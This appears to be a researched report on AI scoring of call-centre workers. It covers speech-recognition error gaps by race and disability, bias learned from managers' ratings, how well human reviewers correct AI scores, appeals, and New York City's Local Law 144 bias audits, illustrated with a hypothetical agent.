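Researchers measure transcription mistakes with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words for every 100 words spoken. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best system now has an error rate of about 2% for speech read aloud and 5–12% for spontaneous speech, which is closer to how people talk on the phone. Noise, emotion, accent and people talking over each other can increase the error rate.

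*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial systems on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States:

| System | White speakers | African American speakers | Mexican American speakers | Yakama speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
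| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The Yakama are a Native American people. Every system had its lowest error rate with white speakers, though IBM's had the same rate with African American speakers. The choice of product also matters a great deal, since Amazon's system made fewer errors with every group than Apple's did with white speakers. The vendors may have improved their products since these tests.

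A difference in transcription error rates can become a larger difference in scores. Suppose a program gives Irene credit for an identity check only if it finds the exact words "date of birth" in the transcript. If errors occur independently in each word, a 7% error rate would make it miss the phrase about 20% of the time, and a 13% rate about 34%. A better program could recognise the check from the rest of the conversation. An employer therefore needs to test the final scores as well as the transcripts.

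Speech impairments cause much higher error rates. Dysarthria is a group of disorders that affect control of the muscles used for speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that earlier studies often found error rates above 30% for moderate cases and above 60% for severe ones. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy is also lower for people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and cognitive impairment. A score that depends on such a transcript would be a poor measure of how well the person did the job.

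A supervisor may also misunderstand or dislike an accent, but can replay a sentence or use the caller's answer to work out what the agent said. None of these tests compared software with supervisors scoring the same calls. For workers with severe speech impairments, though, the software's error rates are high enough to justify human scoring without waiting for that comparison.

### How software can learn managers' bias

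Some vendors train rating software to predict the grades that managers gave in the past. Such software can reproduce the managers' bias even if nobody mentions race or gender. Suppose men and women in a company do equally good work, worth 80 points, but managers give the women 76. Software that predicts 80 for men and 76 for women matches the managers' grades perfectly. Software that gives everyone 80 is fairer, but it differs from the managers by four points for every woman, so a test of agreement with the managers would rank it lower.

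Removing gender from the data may not solve the problem, because the software can infer it from other information, such as part-time hours or career breaks. A model that accurately predicted the retail chain's potential ratings would also predict lower potential for women who went on to outperform men.

Software trained on many managers' ratings may be more consistent than any one manager, because the strictness of some managers and the leniency of others partly cancel out, although biases that most managers share do not.

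Poor agreement with people does not prove that software is wrong either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, 2026), three trained people and five AI systems labeled 2,560 messages from educators. The systems agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other. But an independent expert who compared pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them preferred the human and AI answers about equally often. For several labels, the expert rejected an interpretation that the people shared. An employer would learn more from a similar blind comparison, or from results such as repeat complaints, than from checking whether software agrees with managers.

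### AI feedback in a debt-collection call centre

A field experiment, unlike a comparison of ratings, can show whether AI feedback helps people work better. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 new employees who collected overdue loans by phone for a financial company in Asia. An AI system or an experienced manager reviewed five of each employee's calls every day, identified mistakes and suggested better wording. The company assigned customers to employees at random.

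The company also varied what it told employees about the source of the feedback, and some of them received false information. The average amount that employees in each group collected per day, in local currency, was:

| Actual source of feedback | Source named to employees | Collected per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 |

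AI feedback raised collections by 12.9%, but telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered collections by 5.4%. The AI identified more than twice as many mistakes as the managers and suggested more ways to correct each one. Employees who believed AI had produced their feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

Employees who knew that AI had written their feedback still collected about 7% more than those who knew that a manager had written theirs. To get the best result in the table, an employer would have to lie to its staff. The experiment therefore supports explaining the system better rather than hiding it, although employers might cite the 5.4% loss as a reason not to disclose AI feedback.

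The result may not apply to ratings that affect someone's job. The feedback was for training, and the human-resources department kept control of promotion and dismissal. Tong and colleagues also found that disclosure did less harm among longer-serving employees, and suggested giving AI feedback to veteran staff. But nobody in the experiment had worked at the company for more than seven months, so the experiment provides little evidence about veterans.

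The experiment also lasted only a month and took place before chatbots became common, and chatbots may since have changed how workers react to AI. *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal* (Pan, Froese and Xue, 2025) reports three later experiments with 1,002 participants, but these used imagined appraisals and measured satisfaction, so they do not show whether the effects on collections would recur.

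### What the experiments leave untested

The evidence supports using software to combine reliable measurements and to find specific mistakes in routine work, but it does not show that AI generally rates people better than managers do. Most of the language-model experiments used essays, applications or short exercises, and many of the models they tested are out of date. The recent test closest to Irene's job, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human scorers on retail and telecom calls, but AI agents rather than people had handled the calls.

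There is even less evidence about managers who use a chatbot to draft appraisals. None of these experiments followed real employees to see whether such drafts were more accurate than what managers wrote alone. The nearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), in which indirect clues about a student's gender changed the feedback that models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote on student essays. A similar difference in appraisals could affect a promotion even if the numerical ratings were equal.

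Irene's employer could make the missing comparison itself by having two supervisors and the software independently score the same 500 calls. It could then check which scores best predicted whether callers had to phone again about the same problem, and whether any scores were systematically too low for agents with particular accents. If the software did better than the supervisors on both tests, the employer would have a good reason to prefer it for those calls.

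## Whether human review corrects wrong ratings

If Irene's employer keeps its software, her protection depends largely on a supervisor who can overrule it. European data-protection law, the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act and California's SB 947 all rely on such a person in some form. Experiments have found that reviewers sometimes accept wrong scores, often because they trust the software too much (automation bias), and sometimes change correct ones, often because they trust it too little (algorithm aversion).

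### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Most of the relevant experiments concern hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to choose three of five job applicants for interview, with four minutes for each job. Four of the applicants had similar qualifications, and of these, two were white and two belonged to another racial group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias in them.

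For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose mostly white applicants about half the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. Participants also followed a milder bias, choosing mostly white applicants 75% of the time when the AI favoured them 74% of the time. The advice also influenced participants who said it was poor.

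The applicants were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without picking a worse one. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can pass on an AI's bias in close cases, but it did not test whether they would accept an obvious mistake. The participants also came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters.

Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Some participants had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told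 the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI but favoured men with the discriminatory AI. Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, so some may have put performance ahead of fairness. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

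### Managers who avoid low ratings

UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm that rated customer relationships. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Managers who rejected low ratings tended to worry about their relationship with the employee rather than about flaws in the algorithm.

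This reluctance could help Irene if her low score is wrong. But a manager who overrides scores to avoid conflict will also raise low scores that are correct, and may do less for an employee he doesn't get on with. He has little reason to look for errors in high scores.

Letting managers adjust the final rating made no difference. When they could change the weights that the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used the low rating. They felt they understood it better. However, if every supervisor in Irene's call centre chose different weights, two agents with identical calls could get different scores. It would be safer to let supervisors experiment with the weights to see how the score works, and then apply one set to everyone.

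Overriding software can also make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, cites a study of 15 service companies in which hires were worse on average where managers overrode the software more often. According to the review, this does not mean that less human discretion is always better.

### What helps people notice mistakes

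In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to compare ten figures on greenhouse-gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, with the original tables. The researchers had planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules of the task.

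A supervisor with a recording should similarly find it easier to notice that Irene asked for a date of birth than to decide whether she offered "the right product", because the second judgement requires knowing the products and the employer's standard.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors, but its overall accuracy was almost the same because it also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

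Explanations don't always help reviewers catch wrong ratings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people over-rely on AI less when explanations make the answer easy to check, or when they are asked to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. A link to the relevant moment in a recording would probably help a supervisor more than a paragraph on why the software deducted points.

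A reviewer who catches many errors can still do harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong scores but also changes 10% of the correct ones:

Wrong scores left: 30

Correct scores spoiled: 0.10 × 900 = 90

Total wrong after review: 120

Having a person review every score can make ratings less accurate, because reviewers sometimes change correct scores to wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer instead sees only 100 disputed scores, 50 of them wrong. If the reviewer corrects 35 of the wrong scores but makes five correct ones wrong, the number of wrong scores falls from 50 to 20. Reviewing only disputed scores can therefore be more useful than glancing at all of them, provided that workers see their scores and feel safe disputing them.

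Software can also help choose which decisions to review. In a test of automated hiring, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by how strongly they appeared to be biased. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the applicants harmed by bias, while reviewing a random selection found 6%.

### Recruiters who improved on an AI list

The best evidence that people can reduce an AI's bias in real work comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. An AI system suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could check this list before searching the CV database, or go straight to the search. The database did not show them candidates' names, photographs or gender.

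Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that 1 means equal treatment:

| Method | Women's chance ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Among recruiters who checked the list, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards. Reviewing the AI's suggestions seems to have helped, but searching independently helped more. These recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, whereas Wilson's participants had four minutes to review five.

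The recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. A more equal ratio also does not prove that recruiters chose better candidates. Still, the results are evidence that people do not always copy the software.

### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, wrote the best-known general critique, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and create a false sense of security, while agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

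Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and give evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. The same reasoning applies to Irene's employer, which could answer every complaint by pointing out that a supervisor approves the warnings.

Researchers who study oversight write in The Parliament Magazine that child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and that millions of users have spotted errors by ChatGPT. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The researchers want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

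Both the reply and Green's proposal would make organisations prove that their reviewers can catch mistakes. Green is right that a legal duty to have a reviewer does little to show that the review works. But the Jobindex results suggest that removing reviewers would sometimes make outcomes less fair, so the evidence supports testing human review rather than abandoning it.

### Managers who can correct scores in UK call centres

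*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) covers workers whose jobs closely resemble Irene's. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight centres. In telecommunications and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis (software that classifies a conversation as positive or negative).

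The representatives said sentiment-related measures can affect up to 40% of variable pay. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Vendors and managers said it analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also penalised accents or tone.

Some call centres let agents ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, while others make this difficult. Agents felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them. But many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the software worked.

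Pannini and Benassi measured whether workers considered the system fair, not how many wrong scores managers corrected. Better relations with managers might also explain both the easier reviews and the milder complaints. In *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecommunications call centre workers in the UK and Greece. These workers tended to blame workplace culture, business models and relationships with managers rather than the technology alone.

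### How often appeals succeed

Employers rarely publish the appeal records that could show how often reviewers change a decision. The most detailed figures concern ride-hailing drivers in New York, and they conflict sharply. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a civil-rights organisation's analysis of nearly 350 surveys of drivers who had lost their accounts. Of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% were still locked out.

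The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, replied that its appeals process had reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in the previous year, many within a week. It said this was 90% of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

Both figures may be accurate for the drivers they cover. Drivers who quickly got their accounts back had little reason to answer a survey about deactivation. The guild's figure leaves out drivers who never had a case opened, and Uber (2020) excluded some serious allegations, such as criminal activity, from New York's review panel. If the guild won 4,000 of 4,444 cases but another 4,000 drivers could not open one, only 47% of the 8,444 drivers would have returned to work.

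Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) promises that "a real person" evaluates every appeal and that drivers can upload evidence. It does not report how many appeals drivers file, how many succeed or how long they take. Three days after Uber published it, a drivers' organisation sued the company in California for allegedly failing to provide the appeals process that state law requires (Wallace, 2026).

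In Washington State, a state-contracted centre represents drivers in eligible appeals if a company blocks them for at least three days, according to the Department of Labor and Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. A representative can ask for evidence that a driver may not know exists.

Even complete figures would not directly measure software errors, because companies also deactivate drivers after complaints or failed document checks. In one Chicago case, Uber said AI was not responsible for wrongly marking a driver's licence as fraudulent (Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*).

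### Reviewing one of Irene's calls

Suppose Irene disputes a call that the software scored at 64. She says the score should be 84 because the software missed her identity check. Her supervisor first needs evidence that does not come from the software, so he should listen to the recording and mark the identity check himself before he sees the software's mark. The transcript is not enough, although it would count as corroboration for a dismissal under SB 947.

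The supervisor also needs time to play the recording, whether or not time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the evidence on that question is mixed. If agents check identity in the first minute, this dispute should take only a few minutes.

Correcting the call would add 20 points to one of Irene's 800 monthly calls:

Quality average: 20 ÷ 800 = 0.025 points

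Total score: 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125 points

Irene needs 0.7 points for her bonus, so the supervisor would have to correct 56 calls. The software missed her identity check on 80, and correcting all of them would get her the bonus. He should therefore look for the same mistake in her other calls, starting with those the software marked as lacking a check. Listening to the first minute of all 80 would take 80 minutes.

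The supervisor must have authority to change the marks, recalculate the total and restore the bonus. Otherwise the review could be as symbolic as the one the Amsterdam court criticised in Uber's case. He also should not be appraised worse himself for restoring points or taking longer over disputes. None of the experiments tested such a penalty, but Gaudeul's interviews suggest that reviewers often put their employer's wishes first.

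The reviewer should write down what he heard and why he changed or confirmed the score. Requiring reasons only for changes would make confirming the score less work, and Beck's experiment suggests that he would then miss more errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends checking cases where the reviewer agreed with the system as well as those where he disagreed.

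The employer should report how many scores agents dispute, how many of those scores supervisors change and how long reviews take. A reversal rate of 2% could mean that the software is accurate or that supervisors approve every score, while 60% could mean that the software is poor or that supervisors are lenient. To find out which, the employer could secretly add calls to the review queue for which it already knows the right score. If supervisors correct 18 of 20 wrong scores and leave 19 of 20 right ones alone, agents have good reason to trust the review. If supervisors correct only 4 of the 20 wrong scores, the employer should not use their reviews to justify a warning or a lost bonus.

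## What audits of rating systems can find

A supervisor who reviews Irene's disputed calls can correct her score but can't tell from them whether the software makes the same mistakes with other agents who share her accent. An audit can find such a pattern if it tests for the right errors. The best evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City, whose Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. The city began to enforce it in July 2023.

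### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) requires audits only of software that screens job applicants or employees being considered for promotion, not software used for routine appraisals, bonuses or warnings. Irene's monthly score of 74.3 could come under the law if her employer used it to choose a team leader, but only if the score was the sole factor, counted for more than any other, or was used to override a different conclusion. An employer that gave equal weight to the score and an interview would not need an audit.

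An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the software every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) sets out the method. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor compares groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not by age, disability or accent.

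The law sets no minimum for this "impact ratio". An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the software, although discrimination law still applies, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit or the notice.

### What employers published

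For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Most of the employers sampled were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not represent call centres or warehouses.

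These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a report may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not cover its software, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers publish an audit while disputing that the law requires it. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) reports results from 95,715 application records, but reserves the company's right to argue that the law does not cover its tool.

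Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, which is probably too favourable a picture. In interviews for a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a bad report, because it could help someone sue for discrimination and the lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine.

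A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covered 116 audits published by November 2024. None dealt only with promotion. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Some of the audits had little to do with how employers used the software. Auditors may use invented test data when there are too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

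Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Suppose a company knows that 80 of its applicants are Black and that the software selected 64 of them, or 80%. If the highest group's rate is also 80%, the reported ratio is 1.00. But if another 20 applicants did not state their race and all of them are Black, the true ratio depends on how many of the 20 the software selected:

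None selected: 64 ÷ 100 = 64%, and 64% ÷ 80% = 0.80

All selected: 84 ÷ 100 = 84%, and 84% ÷ 80% = 1.05

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure relies on the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

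### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

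In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, report that the department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the software. The department declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. This is a serious gap, because candidates who never learn that software scored them won't know to complain.

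The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated employment tools. The department also prioritizes pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to enforcing Local Law 144.

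### Equal averages and unequal errors

The test compares the results that groups receive without checking whether those results are right, a weakness that better enforcement would not fix. The NYCLU, a civil-liberties organisation, objects that these audits do not examine whether a tool works as advertised or measures abilities relevant to the job. In an appraisal, two groups can have identical results even though the software makes many more mistakes with one of them.

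A hypothetical company has 1,000 agents whose accents its software handles well (group A) and 1,000 with Irene's accent (group B). In each group, 800 agents do good work and should score 80, while 200 do poor work and should score 60. The cut-off for a bonus is 75. With group B, the software often misses the identity checks that good agents make, but it also misses the wrong information that poor agents give to callers.

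| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good agents wrongly scored 60 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Poor agents wrongly scored 80 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All agents scored 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Average score | 76 | 76 |
| Share who get the bonus | 80% | 80% |

A good agent in group B is three times as likely as a good agent in group A to lose her bonus by mistake. A New York audit would still find nothing wrong, because the averages are equal and the impact ratio is 1.00. The poor agents in group B who wrongly receive a bonus make the overall figures look fair, but this does not help the 120 good agents who lose theirs.

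To find the difference, an auditor needs blind human scores or other independent evidence of who did good work. Because people may also be biased about accents, the auditor should rely mainly on facts that anyone can verify, such as whether the agent asked for a date of birth.

### Why small teams hide the gap

Suppose a single call centre has 20 good agents from each group. At the same error rates, the software would wrongly give a low score to about one agent in group A and three in group B. That difference would be weak evidence of a real disparity, because if chance alone decided which four of the 40 agents were wrongly scored, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. Even with the real threefold difference in risk, group B would have no more errors than group A about one time in five.

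An auditor would need roughly 140 good agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A vendor with many customers could reach that number by combining their data, but an employer with 40 agents could not. Local Law 144 also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

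An auditor can partly avoid the problem by counting errors by call instead of by agent. If the software misses 1% of identity checks in group A and 10% in group B, a sample of 200 calls from each group would contain about two misses for A and 20 for B. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference. The calls should come from many agents, since 200 recordings of one person mainly show how well the software understands that person.

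### What a fuller audit would test

An audit of an appraisal system should follow a score from the original records to its effects on pay and discipline. For Irene's call centre, this would take seven tests:

| Test | What the auditor would do | Data and access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input records | Check that each call belongs to the right agent and that the transcript is accurate | Recordings, transcripts, login records and staff rotas |
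| Calculation | Recalculate a sample of totals | Marks for each call, weights and the exact formula |
| Stability | Score the same calls several times, and again after each update | Permission to run the software, including the old version |
| Independent evidence | Compare scores with blind human marks and with callers' repeat complaints | Recordings and outcomes that the software did not use |
| Errors by group | Compare wrongly low and wrongly high scores | Verified marks, and agents' accent, sex, race, age or disability |
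| Cut-off | Count who loses a bonus at 74, 75 and 76, and compare groups at the cut-off actually used | Every agent's score, and records of pay and discipline |
| Appeals | Compare how often agents appeal, how often they succeed and how long it takes | All appeals, including rejected ones, and a sample of undisputed scores |

Local Law 144 requires little of this. Its audits compare the results of the actual cut-off when software selects people. When software gives scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the score below which someone loses their job. If 500 of the 1,000 agents in each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if 20 agents in group A and 60 in group B fall below the cut-off for dismissal.

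The tests find different faults. Recalculating the totals could have caught the programming mistake that gave 44 Washington teachers the wrong rating, but it would not reveal a bad choice of weights. Comparing scores with repeat complaints might reveal that problem. The appeals test needs a sample of undisputed scores because agents who fear for their jobs may not appeal. A group that rarely appeals can therefore still have many wrong scores.

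Auditors often struggle to get the access they need. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur note that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can measure Irene's transcription errors but can't always explain them. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that vendors let auditors run any test they like through the vendor's servers without seeing the model's internal numbers. Such access could have answered part of the trade-secret objection in the Houston teachers' case.

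### Who does the audit and who sees it

An employer's own staff have the easiest access to pay records, appeals and the cut-off. They can repeat a test every month and stop a faulty score before it affects anyone. But they may hesitate to report that a system their manager bought does not work. A vendor can pool data from many customers, but it has a commercial interest in the result, as it does in its self-assessment under the EU AI Act, and it may not know how employers use the scores.

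An outside auditor has less to lose from bad news, but still has some reason to avoid it. New York City bars auditors who helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can still choose and pay them. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Esther Duflo and three other economists that tested a remedy for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The same arrangement could work for rating software, although nobody appears to have tried it.

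Public reports let workers, unions and researchers compare employers and check the auditor's arithmetic. But they also give employers a reason to avoid audits or withhold bad results, as seems to have happened in New York. Auditors may be franker in confidential reports, but these do little for workers if the employer ignores the findings, and lawyers can keep some of the reports secret under attorney-client privilege. A regulator could receive the full report while the public sees a summary with the error rates, the number of people tested and the amount of missing data. Gerchick and colleagues want a public archive, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

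### The No Robot Bosses Act

Colorado repealed its requirement for annual impact assessments before it took effect, and no federal law requires employers to audit rating systems. A bill in Congress would require audits for decisions about pay, schedules, discipline and dismissal as well as hiring and promotion, so it would apply to Irene's bonus.

The House sponsor's draft of the U.S. Congress' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) would let an employer with at least 11 workers use a system's output only after someone had tested whether the system works, complies with discrimination laws and could have a discriminatory impact. Independent testers would have to check for discrimination every year, and the results would be public. A person would have to corroborate each output independently. Within seven days of a decision, the worker would get an explanation and a machine-readable copy of her data,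 and she could appeal to someone other than the person who corroborated the output.

This goes well beyond Local Law 144, because it requires evidence that the system works and covers more kinds of discrimination, including age and disability. But the annual test covers only discrimination and bias, so it might miss an update that made Irene's software less accurate for everyone. The draft also requires testing for "the lack of any potential discriminatory impact". No finite sample can prove that, so an agency or court would have to decide how small a difference is acceptable.

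Neither version has become law. The House bill, H.R. 6371, dates from 3 December 2025 and was still before the Education and Workforce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025). Senator Edward Markey introduced the Senate bill, S. 4833, on 18 June 2026. It was also in committee in September and had seven sponsors, none of them Republican, according to LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026). This Congress is unlikely to pass either bill before it ends in early January 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed will lapse.

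### Objections to compulsory audits

The most useful tests need not be expensive, although employers object to the cost. If two people each take ten minutes to score a call, they need a combined 167 hours or so to score 500 calls. At $40 an hour, that costs about $6,700, or $17 for each of 400 agents. A small employer would pay more per agent, but it could use the vendor's results for transcription errors and check only its own records, calculations and cut-off.

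Testing for unequal errors also requires sensitive data. Irene may not want her employer to record her ethnic origin or a speech impairment, and in a small team someone could identify her even from a table without names. An outside auditor could collect this information separately, use a code to match it to the scores and report only totals for larger groups. Some workers will still refuse to give it, so the audit should state how much their missing answers could change the result.

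An employer or vendor can also manipulate an audit. The city lets employers limit the historical data to a certain period or region if they explain why, so a company could leave out its worst months. A vendor could tune its software to do well on a known set of test recordings. These tactics are harder if the auditor chooses the tests and error limits in advance and draws a random sample from all real calls.

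Critics' most serious worry is that a weak audit will make a bad system look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even though the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Wright and colleagues reply that even a flawed law can make employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This is a benefit if the tools were worse than the managers who replaced them, but the city's audits cannot show whether they were, because employers do not have to test their managers in the same way.
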